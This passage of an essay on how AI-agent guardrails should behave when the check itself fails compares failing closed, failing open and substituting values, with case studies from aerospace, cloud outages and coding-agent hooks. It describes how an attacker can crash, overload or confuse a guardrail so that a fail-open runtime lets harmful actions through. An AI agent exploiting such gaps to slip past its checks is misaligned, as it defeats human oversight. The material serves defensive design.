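Saltzer and Schroeder described a related dilemma about revoking access to a file that someone is using. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting off access immediately may severely disrupt the user's work. Industrial machine design offers a compromise. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes an immediate removal of power from a controlled stop, in which the machine keeps power until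 it has come to rest. An agent runtime could similarly refuse new payments at once but let an agent that has just paid write its ledger entry. This is sensible if the company is updating a tool, but risky if an attacker controls the agent and could tamper with the ledger.

### Whether there is a safe state

The main objection to stopping is that it protects people only if the stopped system is safe. An automated car that detects a fault on a motorway can't safely halt in its lane. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with hazards from malfunctioning control systems, therefore requires designers to specify a safe state and show that the system can reach it in time.

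ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, expresses the time limit as the fault-tolerant time interval. This is the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The time needed to detect the fault and the time needed to react must together be shorter than this interval:

t(detect) + t(react) < t(fault-tolerant)

If the vehicle can't reach its safe state quickly enough, the designers must provide an emergency operation that keeps it safe until it does. The car on the motorway might drive slowly to the hard shoulder.

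The same calculation is useful for an agent, although the intervals are longer. Suppose the guardrail fails at 02:00 and the runtime blocks a payment due in five days. If an alert reaches the finance team at 08:00 and someone pays the invoice by hand that afternoon, the company loses nothing by waiting. The same would be true if the payment were due at the end of that day. If it were due at 06:00, failing closed would cause a late fee.

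Stopping an agent partway through its work can leave less time to prevent harm. Suppose the agent makes a payment at 02:00, the runtime halts the agent before it records the payment, and another run starts at 03:00. To prevent a second payment, a person or an automated process must correct the ledger within that hour. An alert that people read at 08:00 comes too late. Blocking the first payment would have left the company in a safe state for days, but halting the agent one step later leaves it safe for only an hour. Developers therefore need to define a safe state for each point at which the runtime might stop the agent, as well as for the agent as a whole.

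The interval also depends on whether anyone in the organisation is on call. If nobody is, a runtime that fails closed on a Friday evening may stay stopped until Monday, which makes the reaction time in the inequality a whole weekend. The developer who chose the setting may have assumed that somebody would respond within minutes.

### Half-finished work

What a restart needs depends on where in `lookup; pay; record; report` the agent stopped.

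| Where the agent stopped | What it left behind | What a restart needs |
|---|---|---|
| After `lookup` | No change | Nothing; the agent can begin again |
| After sending `pay`, before a reply | A payment that may or may not have happened | An answer from the bank, or a safe way to repeat the request |
| After `pay` succeeded | A payment missing from the ledger | A stored record that the payment succeeded |
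| After `record` | Correct accounts, but no report | A stored record of the completed steps |

The stored records come from checkpoints, which the runtime saves after each step in storage that survives the end of the process, like Schneider's stable storage. The runtime should also save a note before each risky step. If there is a note that the agent was about to pay but no result after it, the payment may or may not have gone through. Without the note, the next run would have no way to tell this case from one in which the agent never tried to pay.

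A checkpoint can also preserve information that is no longer true. If the runtime resumes an approved payment after three days, the supplier may have changed banks or the company may have withdrawn its approval. Saltzer and Schroeder advise being sceptical of any design that stores the result of an earlier permission check, because the stored result must be updated whenever authority changes. The guardrail should therefore check the payment again when the run resumes.

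A restarted agent can resend a payment without first finding out whether the earlier attempt succeeded if the call is idempotent, meaning that making it twice has the same effect as making it once. A payment service can make calls idempotent by accepting a unique key with each request and ignoring a second request with the same key.

Fatmi tested a version of this in Faramesh, which converts each proposed action into a standard form and hashes it. When 64 concurrent workers submitted a million duplicates of one request, the action ran only once. The standard form removes differences such as field order or a trailing space, but it would not necessarily match two requests if a language model worded the payment description differently, as a restarted agent may well do. If a supplier sends two genuine invoices for the same amount, a hash of the amount and account alone would wrongly treat the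 second payment as a duplicate. A key that the runtime takes from the invoice number avoids both problems.

If a guardrail stops a run partway, the runtime may be able to reverse the effects of earlier steps with compensating actions, such as cancelling an order or entering a correction in the ledger. Database engineers use the term "saga" for a sequence of steps that each have a compensating action. Some steps have none, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read. The developer can reduce the damage from a stop by changing the order of the steps. For example, if the agent writes a "payment pending" entry in the ledger before it pays, a stop at any later point leaves an entry that people and other runs can see.

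All three remedies require further actions, but when the guardrail is down, a runtime that fails closed blocks the ledger correction along with the next payment. The strictest setting can therefore prevent the agent from reaching the safe state that was supposed to justify stopping.

### Actions approved in advance

This difficulty is more physical for robots, because a robot may stop while gripping someone's arm or blocking a corridor. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a design that fails closed with a few exceptions. A language model plans the robot's movements, and an operator signs a mission that specifies the permitted actions, objects, places and limits. One gate checks each proposed action against the signed mission, and another checks that the action is physically safe. The robot moves only if both gates accept.

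Ordinary mission actions fail closed. The first gate rejects an action if the signature is invalid, a field is missing, its information about the robot is out of date, or the checking code itself raises an error. The gate returns a reason code that distinguishes verdicts from faults, but it rejects the action either way. Chepuri and Srivastava warn against fallback paths, such as a controller that executes the model's raw output when the gate crashes.

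They then suggest a small set of emergency actions that a separate policy authorises in advance. The robot may stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help. It may take each action only in narrowly defined states. This is still a form of failing closed, because somebody has approved every action the robot can take before a fault occurs.

Chepuri and Srivastava report no trial in which the gate crashed and the robot had to rely on its emergency actions. Their experiments tested the gate's verdicts while it was working. Across 240 attack trials with two language models, the models proposed 109 actions outside the signed mission, and the gate rejected all of them. In a separate set of hand-built cases, it also accepted all seven legitimate actions.

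A mistake in their experiments suggests why the conditions matter. An early mission should have let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but it omitted that condition. The gate therefore accepted a return that it should have refused, and refused the same action once the researchers added the condition. Attackers have a reason to look for such gaps, since a false emergency can keep a robot from doing its job without making it do anything dangerous. The conditions should therefore depend on trusted sensors, not on a sign or message that the language model has read.

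For the invoice agent, a developer could pre-authorise an alert to the finance team and a ledger entry for any payment the bank has confirmed. Neither action moves money, and together they would close the one-hour gap in the earlier example. The runtime should copy the amount and account from the bank's confirmation so that a misled model can't use the exception to falsify the ledger.

### Ariane 501

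On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two components that shut themselves down as their specification required.

The components were inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other was on standby. Both ran a program that aligned their instruments before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because a countdown procedure for the earlier Ariane 4 had required it.

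This program converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large. The developers had identified seven variables at risk of this error and protected four of them. They left this one unprotected because they thought its value would stay within limits, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check.

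After any software exception, a unit had to report its failure, store the details and shut down its processor. The standby unit failed first, and the active one failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. It treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Aerodynamic forces then tore the rocket apart.

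The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wrote that the decision to shut down the processor "finally proved fatal". It blamed a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. If a chip breaks in one unit, it makes sense to shut that unit down and switch to the other. But a software error can stop both, because they run the same program on the same input. Many companies run several copies of a guardrail, which protects them when a server fails, but not when an invoice contains something that crashes the guardrail's code, since every copy that receives the invoice will crash.

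The units also stopped more of their work than they needed to. The error arose in a program that the rocket no longer used, and the Board described both units as still healthy when they switched off. The Board recommended confining exceptions to individual tasks where possible. The comparable mistake in an agent would be ending a whole payment run because an optional style check on its final report crashed.

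The diagnostic data was also mistaken for normal output, like the zeros from Cloudflare's old proxy. An agent runtime can cause the same mistake by putting a guardrail's error code where the agent expects a tool's result. If a balance lookup returns "504", a common code for a timeout, the agent may report a balance of 504 euros. A separate status field makes this mistake less likely.

By Schlichting and Schneider's definition, the Ariane units were not fail-stop processors, because their erroneous output reached another machine. But halting silently would not have saved the rocket. The Board considered the loss inevitable once both units had failed, because the rocket had no other source of guidance and the units could not restart in flight. The Board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its "best effort data". That advice suits a component whose output a moving vehicle needs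 continuously. It is a much weaker argument for letting an unapproved payment through, because an unpaid invoice can usually wait until morning.

### The stop requirement in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring and credit scoring. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

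The requirement does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

An agent that only pays a company's suppliers probably falls outside the high-risk category. For high-risk agents, the Act covers stops that a person initiates but does not set a fail mode for a guardrail that times out. It requires the system to halt in a safe state, so a stop button that ends the process mid-transaction may not be enough. The Act does not define "safe state", so the provider has to work out what it means for each system and each step at which someone might press the button.

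## The case for letting the action through

Suppose an agent makes 50 checked tool calls per run, and its guardrail returns a verdict on 99.9% of them. If a missing verdict ends the run and faults are independent, the guardrail will end about 5% of runs (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), whatever the agent was doing. In practice, faults tend to cluster because a single outage can leave every agent without verdicts at once.

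The main argument for failing open is that a guardrail that fails closed is a single point of failure. If it breaks, it blocks every action that depends on it, not just the few that are violations. When violations are rare and do little damage, a few hours of blocked work can do more harm than the violations would have.

cdot65's *Design Decisions*, the notes for a tool that scans developers' AI prompts and responses, applies this reasoning to every error, on the grounds that "Security scanning is a guardrail, not a gate." That covers an unreachable scanner, which will probably come back. It also covers a missing configuration file, which stays missing until somebody notices, so a developer could work for months without any scanning.

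### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Google Cloud rents computing power and software services to other companies. Requests to its programming interfaces pass through Service Control, which checks whether each request is authorised, complies with policy and stays within the customer's usage quota. Ventrata, one of the affected customers, reproduces Google's incident report in full on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

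On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. Engineers released it region by region, but the new code ran only for a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed during the release. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the databases that Service Control reads, and copies reached every region within seconds. The new code had no error handling for blank fields, so Service Control crashed and restarted repeatedly worldwide, and requests that needed its approval failed with server errors. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* names OpenAI, Shopify and MailChimp among the companies affected.

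Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had applied the new code's off switch everywhere within 40 minutes. Most regions then began to recover, but in the largest ones the restarting programs overloaded their database, and us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. According to Google (2025), the whole incident lasted three hours.

According to Google's first analysis, repeated in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, engineers recovered from the worldwide outage by bypassing the faulty quota check. A fail-open setting would have bypassed it automatically. Some customers might have exceeded their quotas while the check was bypassed, but that is a small loss compared with the outage.

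Google then promised to split Service Control into modules so that "the functionality is isolated and fails open", which would let it serve requests even when one of its checks fails. Separate modules also allow a different fail mode for each check. This matters because a request that skips the quota check may use too much capacity, while one that skips authorisation may expose a customer's data. Google did not say that authorisation would fail open. It also promised to roll out policy data gradually and to put new code behind switches that are off by default. Either measure might have contained this outage without a change of fail mode.

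### CrowdStrike and emergency exits

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty detection file to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. Falcon runs partly in the core of the operating system, so when it crashed on the file, the whole computer crashed, and many crashed again at every restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices.

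When CrowdStrike's Falcon failed, computers stopped because it ran in the Windows kernel, not because CrowdStrike had decided that they should. A guardrail inside the agent's own process can cause the same problem, because a severe enough crash ends the runtime before it can apply any fail mode. If the guardrail runs as a separate process, the runtime survives and can still apply one.

Emergency exits are designed to fail open. Magnetic locks on escape routes must usually release when the power fails, because people trapped in a fire may die, whereas an unlocked building only risks theft. Many exits avoid this trade-off with a mechanical bar that always opens the door from the inside while the outer handle stays locked. During a guard fault, an agent runtime could similarly let the agent save its work and report to a person but block payments. The case for failing open is weaker for most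 other agent actions, because few are as urgent as escaping a fire.

### Observe-only rollouts

In all of these cases the check had broken, but some products also let actions through after a working guardrail has flagged them. In observe mode, as Shaw calls it in Oathpost, the guardrail evaluates each action and records its decision, but the action always proceeds. Developers use this mode to see what a new guardrail would block before it can disrupt anything. Merge's *AI guardrails*, the manual of a product that connects agents to other companies' software, suggests setting a guardrail to log leaked passwords in tool results for a week, reading what it caught, and only then switching it to block.

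TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI traffic, offers three settings that keep verdicts and faults apart.

| Setting | Guardrail finds a violation | Guardrail returns an error |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce | Block | Block |
| Enforce But Ignore On Error | Block | Let through |
| Audit | Let through and log | Let through |

TrueFoundry advises customers to start in Audit because one blocked call can ruin an agent's whole chain of steps. It recommends the middle setting next, and reserves the strictest for compliance checks such as those on personal data.

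Audit and the middle setting need different justifications. If a guardrail in Audit flags a changed bank account on an invoice, the agent pays it anyway, and the company records the fraud without stopping it. This is defensible for a short trial if the agent was already making payments without a guardrail, since the trial makes nothing worse. It is much harder to defend if the company allowed the agent to make payments only because it would have a guardrail. Under the middle setting, the guardrail would have blocked this payment unless a fault had let it through.

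### How developers configure the choice

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, has an explicit setting for the fail mode. Before it accepts a change, such as a request to start a program, it can send the change to an outside service called an admission webhook for approval. If the webhook denies the change, Kubernetes rejects it. If the webhook times out or returns an error, the result depends on the `failurePolicy` setting. `Fail` rejects the change, and `Ignore` lets it continue. By default, the webhook times out after 10 seconds and the policy is `Fail`.

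Failing closed, the default, can prevent an operator from recovering from a crash. If a webhook that checks every new program crashes, Kubernetes may block its replacement, because the replacement must also pass the webhook's check. Operators usually avoid this by exempting the part of the system where the webhook runs.

Coding agents mostly have the opposite default. Their hooks are scripts or services, supplied by the user or the user's company, that the agent's runtime calls at set points, such as before a tool runs. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a hook blocks a call by ending with exit code 2. If it ends with almost any other error code, fails to start or times out, the call normally continues. Those other codes include 1, which scripts usually use to report failure, so a developer who follows that convention may write a security check that never blocks anything. A mistyped path to the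 script also lets the call through, although the user sees an error notice.

When a hook in Claude Code returns no decision, the call still has to pass the normal permission system, which may ask the user. Since version 2.1.295, developers can also set `onFailure` to "block" for hooks that run a command or contact a web service. Cursor's *Hooks* describes a similar option for that coding tool, `failClosed`. It is off by default. When it is on, the action is blocked if the hook crashes, times out or returns an unreadable reply.

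*Agent Shell hard-locks*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, shows why someone might leave `failClosed` off. The user had turned it on for a hook that checked shell commands. A fault in Cursor sometimes prevented hooks from starting, and the agent then couldn't run any commands. The problem often went away after a few minutes without a restart.

Merge's guardrails use a language model, the evaluator, to judge each call against rules written in plain English. If the evaluator is unreachable or returns no verdict, the call continues, but Merge records an evaluation failure, not a pass. Its manual calls this a deliberate trade-off and warns that a guardrail that keeps failing "is enforcing nothing".

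| System | Default when the check fails | How to get the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes webhook | Reject the change | Set `failurePolicy` to `Ignore` |
| Claude Code hook | Usually pass the call to the permission system | Set `onFailure` to "block" |
| Cursor hook | Let the action proceed | Set `failClosed` to true |
| Oathpost | Let the call proceed and raise an alert | Set the fail mode to closed |
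| Merge guardrail | Let the call proceed and mark the failure | Use a blocking pattern rule instead |

### One policy at four interception points

An operator may set the fail mode correctly and still not know when it will apply. Shaw's November 2026 study tested this indirectly, by checking whether a policy has the same effect wherever a guardrail intercepts a call. Oathpost can intercept calls in the agent's code, a gateway in front of a tool server, a proxy on the agent's network connection, and a coding agent's hook. All four send the call to the same decision service, which applies the policy and records the decision.

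Shaw replayed 186 of Oathpost's own test cases and 1,360 generated ones with unusual inputs, such as odd spellings of network addresses. Shaw used the interception point in the agent's code as the baseline and compared the other three interception points with it on every case they could carry. In each of three runs, all 1,865 comparisons matched on decisions, verdicts on individual rules and changes to arguments, and each call left exactly one matching audit record.

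The network proxy accounts for 1,173 of those matches. The gateway and the hook could each be tested on fewer than a quarter of the cases, mostly because of how the test software operated them, so the study provides less evidence about those two.

The exception was the hook defect mentioned earlier, which five generated cases exposed. A preliminary check rejected some unusual argument values that the decision service could have handled. Fail-closed sessions refused these calls without a record, while fail-open sessions passed them unchecked to the coding agent's own permission system. The hook then showed the user a message saying that observe mode had let the call run, even when the session was meant to enforce the policy.

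Oathpost's fail-open default applied even to roles that enforced the policy, so an operator who switched a role from observe to enforce and changed nothing else would still have let calls through unchecked when the check failed. Shaw concludes that operators should set the fail mode to closed before they treat enforcement as a real control. The evidence is limited because Shaw built the system under test and demonstrated the defect with a stand-in for the decision service and no real coding agent. The study therefore does not show a forbidden call running.

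In another experiment, Shaw introduced small errors, one at a time, into the code of Oathpost's two policy engines, which must agree before the service decides. In 228 of the 343 altered versions that loaded, the engines disagreed on at least one test case. Shaw describes this as failing closed, since the service gives no answer instead of a wrong one. But for the software that queries the service, a missing answer is a guard fault, and under the default fail mode the call would presumably go ahead. The service's failing closed therefore helps only if that software also fails closed.

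### When an attacker causes the fault

The lesson of Google's outage depends on the assumption that faults are unrelated to whether an action is harmful. Suppose one call in 10,000 is malicious and the guardrail fails at random on one call in 1,000. A runtime that fails open then lets through about one unchecked malicious call in every 10 million. If the attacker can make the guardrail fail on demand, every malicious call gets through, which raises the figure to one in 10,000 and leaves the guardrail stopping only accidents and careless attackers.

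Shaw's defect meets this condition, because hidden instructions in a document can influence the arguments the agent writes. A guardrail may also reach the right verdict but fail to return it correctly. *beforeShellExecution hook*, another report on Cursor's forum, describes a script that tried to refuse a command but sent a malformed response. Cursor treated the response as no objection and allowed the command. Someone replying on the forum agreed that for security hooks "fail-open behavior is the wrong default".

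Guardrails that use a language model are also more likely to fail on hostile text than on ordinary text, because the model may refuse to answer or answer in the wrong format. Merge wraps the content in markers so that its evaluator treats planted instructions as data. That should help against instructions to approve a call, but text that confuses the evaluator could still keep it from reaching a verdict, and the call would continue.

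*BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) takes the opposite approach in a proxy that stops web users from reaching other people's data. If one of the proxy's language models refuses to answer or produces something unreadable, the proxy treats the request as suspicious. In tests on six applications, its two main versions blocked every attack and wrongly blocked at most 0.7% of legitimate requests. The tests don't isolate the effect of this rule, and one of the two versions settled most requests without using a model.

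An attacker can also overload the guardrail for everyone. cdot65's tool has a circuit breaker, which stops calls to a service for a while after repeated failures, and all content passes unscanned during that time. A short burst of errors could therefore leave the system unguarded for longer than the errors last.

Attackers can exploit a fail-closed runtime too, as in the earlier example of a malformed invoice that holds up everyone's payments. But that attack only causes a delay, whereas a fail-open runtime may pay the attacker, so a company that expects attacks should usually accept the delay. An exception is an agent that sends fraud warnings, since an attacker would benefit from blocking them.

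### Alerts, gap markers, time limits and reversible actions

Defenders of failing open have several replies to the problem of attackers. The simplest is to alert a person whenever an action goes unchecked, though even a prompt alert normally arrives after the action. The alert also must not depend on the service that failed. During Google's outage, the company took about an hour to post its first notice because its status page was also down, and some customers lost the monitoring they ran on Google Cloud.

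A gap marker, a stored record that an action ran without a guardrail decision, is more useful for repairs. Merge's evaluation failures serve this purpose. The counter in Oathpost's hook is less useful because it shows how many calls went unchecked but not which ones. If the markers identify the calls, the runtime can submit those calls to the guardrail once the guardrail recovers, and people can deal with whatever it finds. This works only if the runtime writes the markers reliably, and only for damage that someone can still undo.

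Developers can also limit how long a runtime stays open. A ten-minute limit would let the invoice agent keep working while its guardrail restarts, but not throughout an outage as long as Google's. Limiting the number or total value of unchecked payments works similarly and also caps the loss. An attacker who needs only one payment can still succeed within either limit.

The pattern of faults also helps the runtime distinguish an outage from a fault caused by a particular call. If the guardrail fails on every call, it is probably down. If it handles other calls normally but fails twice on the same one, that call is probably causing the fault, and the runtime should refuse the call. An attacker would then have to bring down the whole guardrail to get an action through, which is harder and more conspicuous than making it fail on one call.

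The most effective limit is to fail open only for reversible actions, as fault-tolerance theory suggested. If the runtime holds payments during a guard fault, an attacker who caused the fault might still get a misleading draft report through, but a person could correct it.

Deciding which actions are reversible is difficult. Looking up a supplier's bank details changes nothing, but if the agent then emails them to a stranger, the company can't get them back. Lookups can therefore safely fail open only if outgoing messages fail closed. Command-line tools are harder to classify, because the same tool can list files or delete them. Claude Code lets developers limit a hook to commands that match a pattern, but Anthropic describes this filter as best-effort and recommends the permission system for hard rules.

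A runtime can also fall back on a simpler check. Merge advises customers to use fixed pattern rules to protect data that must never leave the company, and these rules work even when the evaluator is unavailable. The invoice agent's payment tool could have its own rule that allows payments only to accounts the company has already verified and only up to a set amount. If the main guardrail went down, routine payments could continue, and an attacker who had caused the outage still couldn't send money to an unverified account.

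## The case for substituting something else

Suppose the invoice agent processes 300 invoices in one nightly run, and a guardrail for personal data flags something in 1% of them. If the runtime ends the run at the first interception, only about one run in 20 will finish (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). Letting the flagged text through allows the run to continue, but gives the model passport numbers and home addresses it doesn't need. If the runtime removes the passport number and passes on the rest of the invoice, the agent can still read the amount and pay the invoice.

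At its best, substitution keeps useful work going, hides the secret and stops one bad item from ending a long task. A refusal notice would also let the agent process the other invoices, but somebody would have to handle the refused one by hand. An unmarked substitute, like the filtered directory listing described earlier, also hides the interception from an attacker, though it misleads honest readers too.

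Substitutes come in several kinds, and each is harmless under different conditions.

| Kind | Example | When it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted text | An invoice without the passport number | The task doesn't need the missing part |
| Default or empty value | A discount of zero when the discount lookup fails | Little depends on the true value |
| Last good value | Yesterday's exchange rate | The true value changes slowly |
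| Safe action | A draft payment that a person must release | The action is safe in the present situation |
| Weaker model | A less capable model answers the request | It can do the task but not the harm |

Edit automata can make replacements like these, but the proofs about them leave the choice of replacement to the designer. Most of the evidence on how to choose comes from older kinds of software and from machines.

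### Failure-oblivious computing

A C program can try to read or write memory outside the bounds of a piece of data, which may crash the program or let an attacker take it over. Some compilers add checks that stop the program at the first invalid access. In *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004) kept the checks but let the program continue. Their compiler adds code that discards invalid writes and supplies made-up values for invalid reads.

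Even made-up values have to be chosen carefully. Midnight Commander, a file manager, has a loop that sometimes searches past the end of its data for a "/" character. If none of the made-up values is a "/", the loop never ends. The compiler therefore supplies a sequence that runs through all the small integers, with extra zeros and ones because programs read those most often.

Rinard and colleagues tested five widely used programs with known memory errors. They compared the ordinary version of each program with one that stopped at the first error and one that kept running after errors.

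| Program | Input that triggers the error | Version that stops | Version that carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine (email) | A sender's name with many special characters | Quits while loading the mailbox | Shortens the name in a list that shows only its beginning |
| Apache (web server) | An address that fills more than ten slots | Ends one worker process and starts another | Discards the extra entries, which nothing uses |
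| Sendmail (mail delivery) | A malformed email address | Fails at startup | Rejects the address as too long |
| Midnight Commander | An archive containing certain links | Quits | Shows the links as broken |
| Mutt (email) | An unusual folder name | Quits before the screen appears | Reports that the folder doesn't exist |

The ordinary versions crashed or were open to attack, while every version that carried on kept serving its users. The group ran its own website on the version of Apache that carried on for nine months, periodically attacking it, and saw no anomalies. When several machines flooded Apache with bad requests, this version served legitimate ones about 5.7 times as fast as the version that stopped, which kept having to replace its workers.

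Restarting the email programs did not help. The message that stopped Pine was still in the mailbox, so Pine stopped again every time it loaded. This is the best argument in the study for substitution over stopping, and it also applies to agents. If one invoice trips a guardrail every time the agent reads it, a runtime that ends the run and retries will never get past that invoice.

The results are weaker evidence for inventing data than they first appear. In Pine and Apache, the lost data made no difference to the result. In the other three programs, the damaged value reached ordinary error handling, which rejected it or reported a problem. None of the five programs accepted an invented value as correct and went on to rely on it. The main errors were also attempts to write too much data, so the tests relied more on discarding writes than on inventing values for reads.

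### How far a wrong value travels

Rinard and colleagues attribute their success to short error-propagation distances, meaning that a wrong value affects little of the later computation. A mail or web server handles one request and then returns to its starting point for the next, so an error in one request has little or no effect on later ones. The researchers expected their method to suit numerical programs less well, because one wrong number can spread through most of the calculation.

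An agent that handles 300 invoices in one conversation resembles the numerical program, because the model's input at each step includes every earlier tool result. If the runtime substitutes an exchange rate of 1 for the real rate on the third invoice, the agent may reuse that rate for the remaining 297. Developers can limit how far the error spreads by starting a new conversation for each invoice, although errors can still spread through the ledger.

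The servers also had code that rejected malformed values. A language model will often accept any plausible text, but the tools around it can be stricter. International bank account numbers, for example, contain check digits, and a random string of the right form passes the check only about once in 97 tries. A payment tool that verifies the check digits would stop most invented account numbers, but not last month's account number, which is well formed.

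Substitution also carries a longer-term risk. Rinard and colleagues warn of a bystander effect, in which developers who know a system compensates for errors make less effort to remove them. They suggest banning the technique during development, and their compiler can log each error it hides. A runtime that quietly patches its tools' results could leave a broken tool in service for months.

### Simplex and shields

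Control engineers substitute actions as well as values. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for machines whose best controller is too complex to verify. Simplex adds a second controller that performs less well but is simple enough to prove safe. The complex controller normally runs the machine, and a decision module switches to the simple one when necessary.

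The handover must come early enough. Engineers first work out the recovery region R, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. In state x, the module allows a command u from the complex controller only if

Reach(x, u) ⊆ R

where Reach(x, u) is the set of states that the machine could enter before the next check. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. If the machine starts inside R, it is still inside R at every later check, so the simple controller can always rescue it. The argument assumes nothing about the complex controller, which might as well be a neural network.

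Shields apply the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh and colleagues start from a formal safety rule and a model of how the environment can respond. An algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment and computes which actions leave the learner a way to stay safe. The shield either offers the learner only those actions or lets it choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice.

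When the shield replaces an action, the designer can penalise the learner for its original choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. If the learner gets the replacement's reward, it may never stop choosing the unsafe action, because that choice appears to work. The shield then has to stay in place after training.

These guarantees need several conditions, and the invoice agent meets only some of them.

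| Condition | Does the invoice agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| The fallback is simple enough to verify | Yes, if it is ordinary code that holds the payment |
| The fallback is safe whenever it might take over | Partly, since holding a payment is safe only until the due date |
| The monitor knows the current state | Partly, since it can read the ledger but can't tell whether an invoice is genuine |
| The monitor can predict what an action will do | Yes for a ledger entry, no for a message to a supplier |
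| The agent can find out which action ran | Only if the runtime tells it or it can check |

When an agent edits files in an isolated copy of a project, the runtime can restore the last saved copy from almost any state and can observe everything that has changed. Once the agent can also send messages or publish its code, restoring the saved copy no longer undoes all the consequences of its actions.

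The last condition is easy to overlook because many machine controllers measure the machine afresh at every cycle and correct themselves after a takeover. But some controllers also add up past errors. If their commands have no effect for a while, the total keeps growing, and they can overreact when they regain control. Engineers call this integral windup, and a common remedy is to feed the controller the command that the machine actually carried out. An agent plans from its conversation, so it has even more need to be told when the runtime saved a draft payment instead of sending the money.

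### Substitute values with a quality flag

Factories often have to keep running when a sensor fails, and their software has a standard way to label the value that replaces the sensor's reading. OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging industrial data, attaches a 32-bit status code to a value. According to the OPC Foundation, the code's two highest bits indicate whether the value is good, bad or uncertain. The foundation's *StatusCode* defines "bad" as meaning that the operation failed and its results can't be used.

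The lower bits encode the reason, and several of the "uncertain" codes correspond to the kinds of substitute listed earlier. OPC Labs' *UncertainNoCommunicationLastUsableValue Field*, from a software toolkit's manual, describes a code for the last good value after communication has failed. The documentation for ROS, a software framework for robots, also lists `UncertainSubstituteValue` and `UncertainInitialValue`. OPC Labs' *SubstituteValue Property* describes a value that a program publishing data can have ready in advance, to include when the real one has a bad status.

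The flag helps only if every program that handles the value passes it on. According to Cognite's *Reference*, the company's industrial data service treats a data point without a status code as good. If an older program stores the number but drops the code, the next program will treat a substitute as a measurement. By contrast, Cognite may treat uncertain values as bad by default.

Tool results for agents could follow the same pattern, with separate fields for the value, its status, its source and its age. Code can then apply rules based on the status, even if the model's output doesn't take it into account. A payment tool could reject any account number whose status is not "good", while a report-writing tool could accept uncertain values and print a warning beside them.

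PROFIsafe, a protocol for safety signals on industrial networks, also substitutes default values. When a message arrives late or fails its checksum, the receiver switches to fail-safe values, usually zeros, and sets a status bit to report the switch. Designers arrange the signals so that zero is the safe reading. A light curtain, for instance, sends 1 while nothing interrupts its beam, so a substituted zero stops the machine just as a hand in the beam would. Cloudflare's zero bot score was not a safe default, because its customers' rules treated zero as strong evidence of a bot.

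PROFIsafe also keeps the fail-safe values in place after a communication fault clears, until someone acknowledges the fault. This prevents a machine from starting up unexpectedly when its connection is intermittent. Airbus's flight computers had no comparable safeguard in 2008.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send intermittent wrong values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed before the crew diverted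 to Learmonth.

The computers were reacting to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. They received three readings of it, one from each unit, and normally used the average of the first two. If either of these differed greatly from the other readings, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This was a last-good-value substitute, so a single brief spike would have had no effect.

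The design failed when a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first. The first spike had made the computers switch to the remembered value, and the second arrived just as they stopped using it. FlightGlobal reported that the computers then treated the second spike as valid data. The substitute was reasonable, but when it expired the computers accepted data from the same faulty unit again without an adequate check.

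A quality flag would not have helped, because the unit's built-in tests had no check for this type of error and did not detect the fault. The ATSB found that many spikes probably arose when the unit's processor attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The unit flagged its faulty inertial data as invalid, but it sent the angle-of-attack spikes as valid.

The accident does not show that holding the last good value is a bad method in general. The ATSB called the method "very effective" and found no other pitch-down caused by this weakness in over 28 million flight hours. The computers also could not have just stopped, because the aircraft needs accurate angle-of-attack data throughout the flight.

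Airbus changed both the substitute and the rule for returning to normal. According to ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011), the new software has no 1.2-second memory. It monitors each unit's readings for consistency, and if it finds a problem with a unit, it rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

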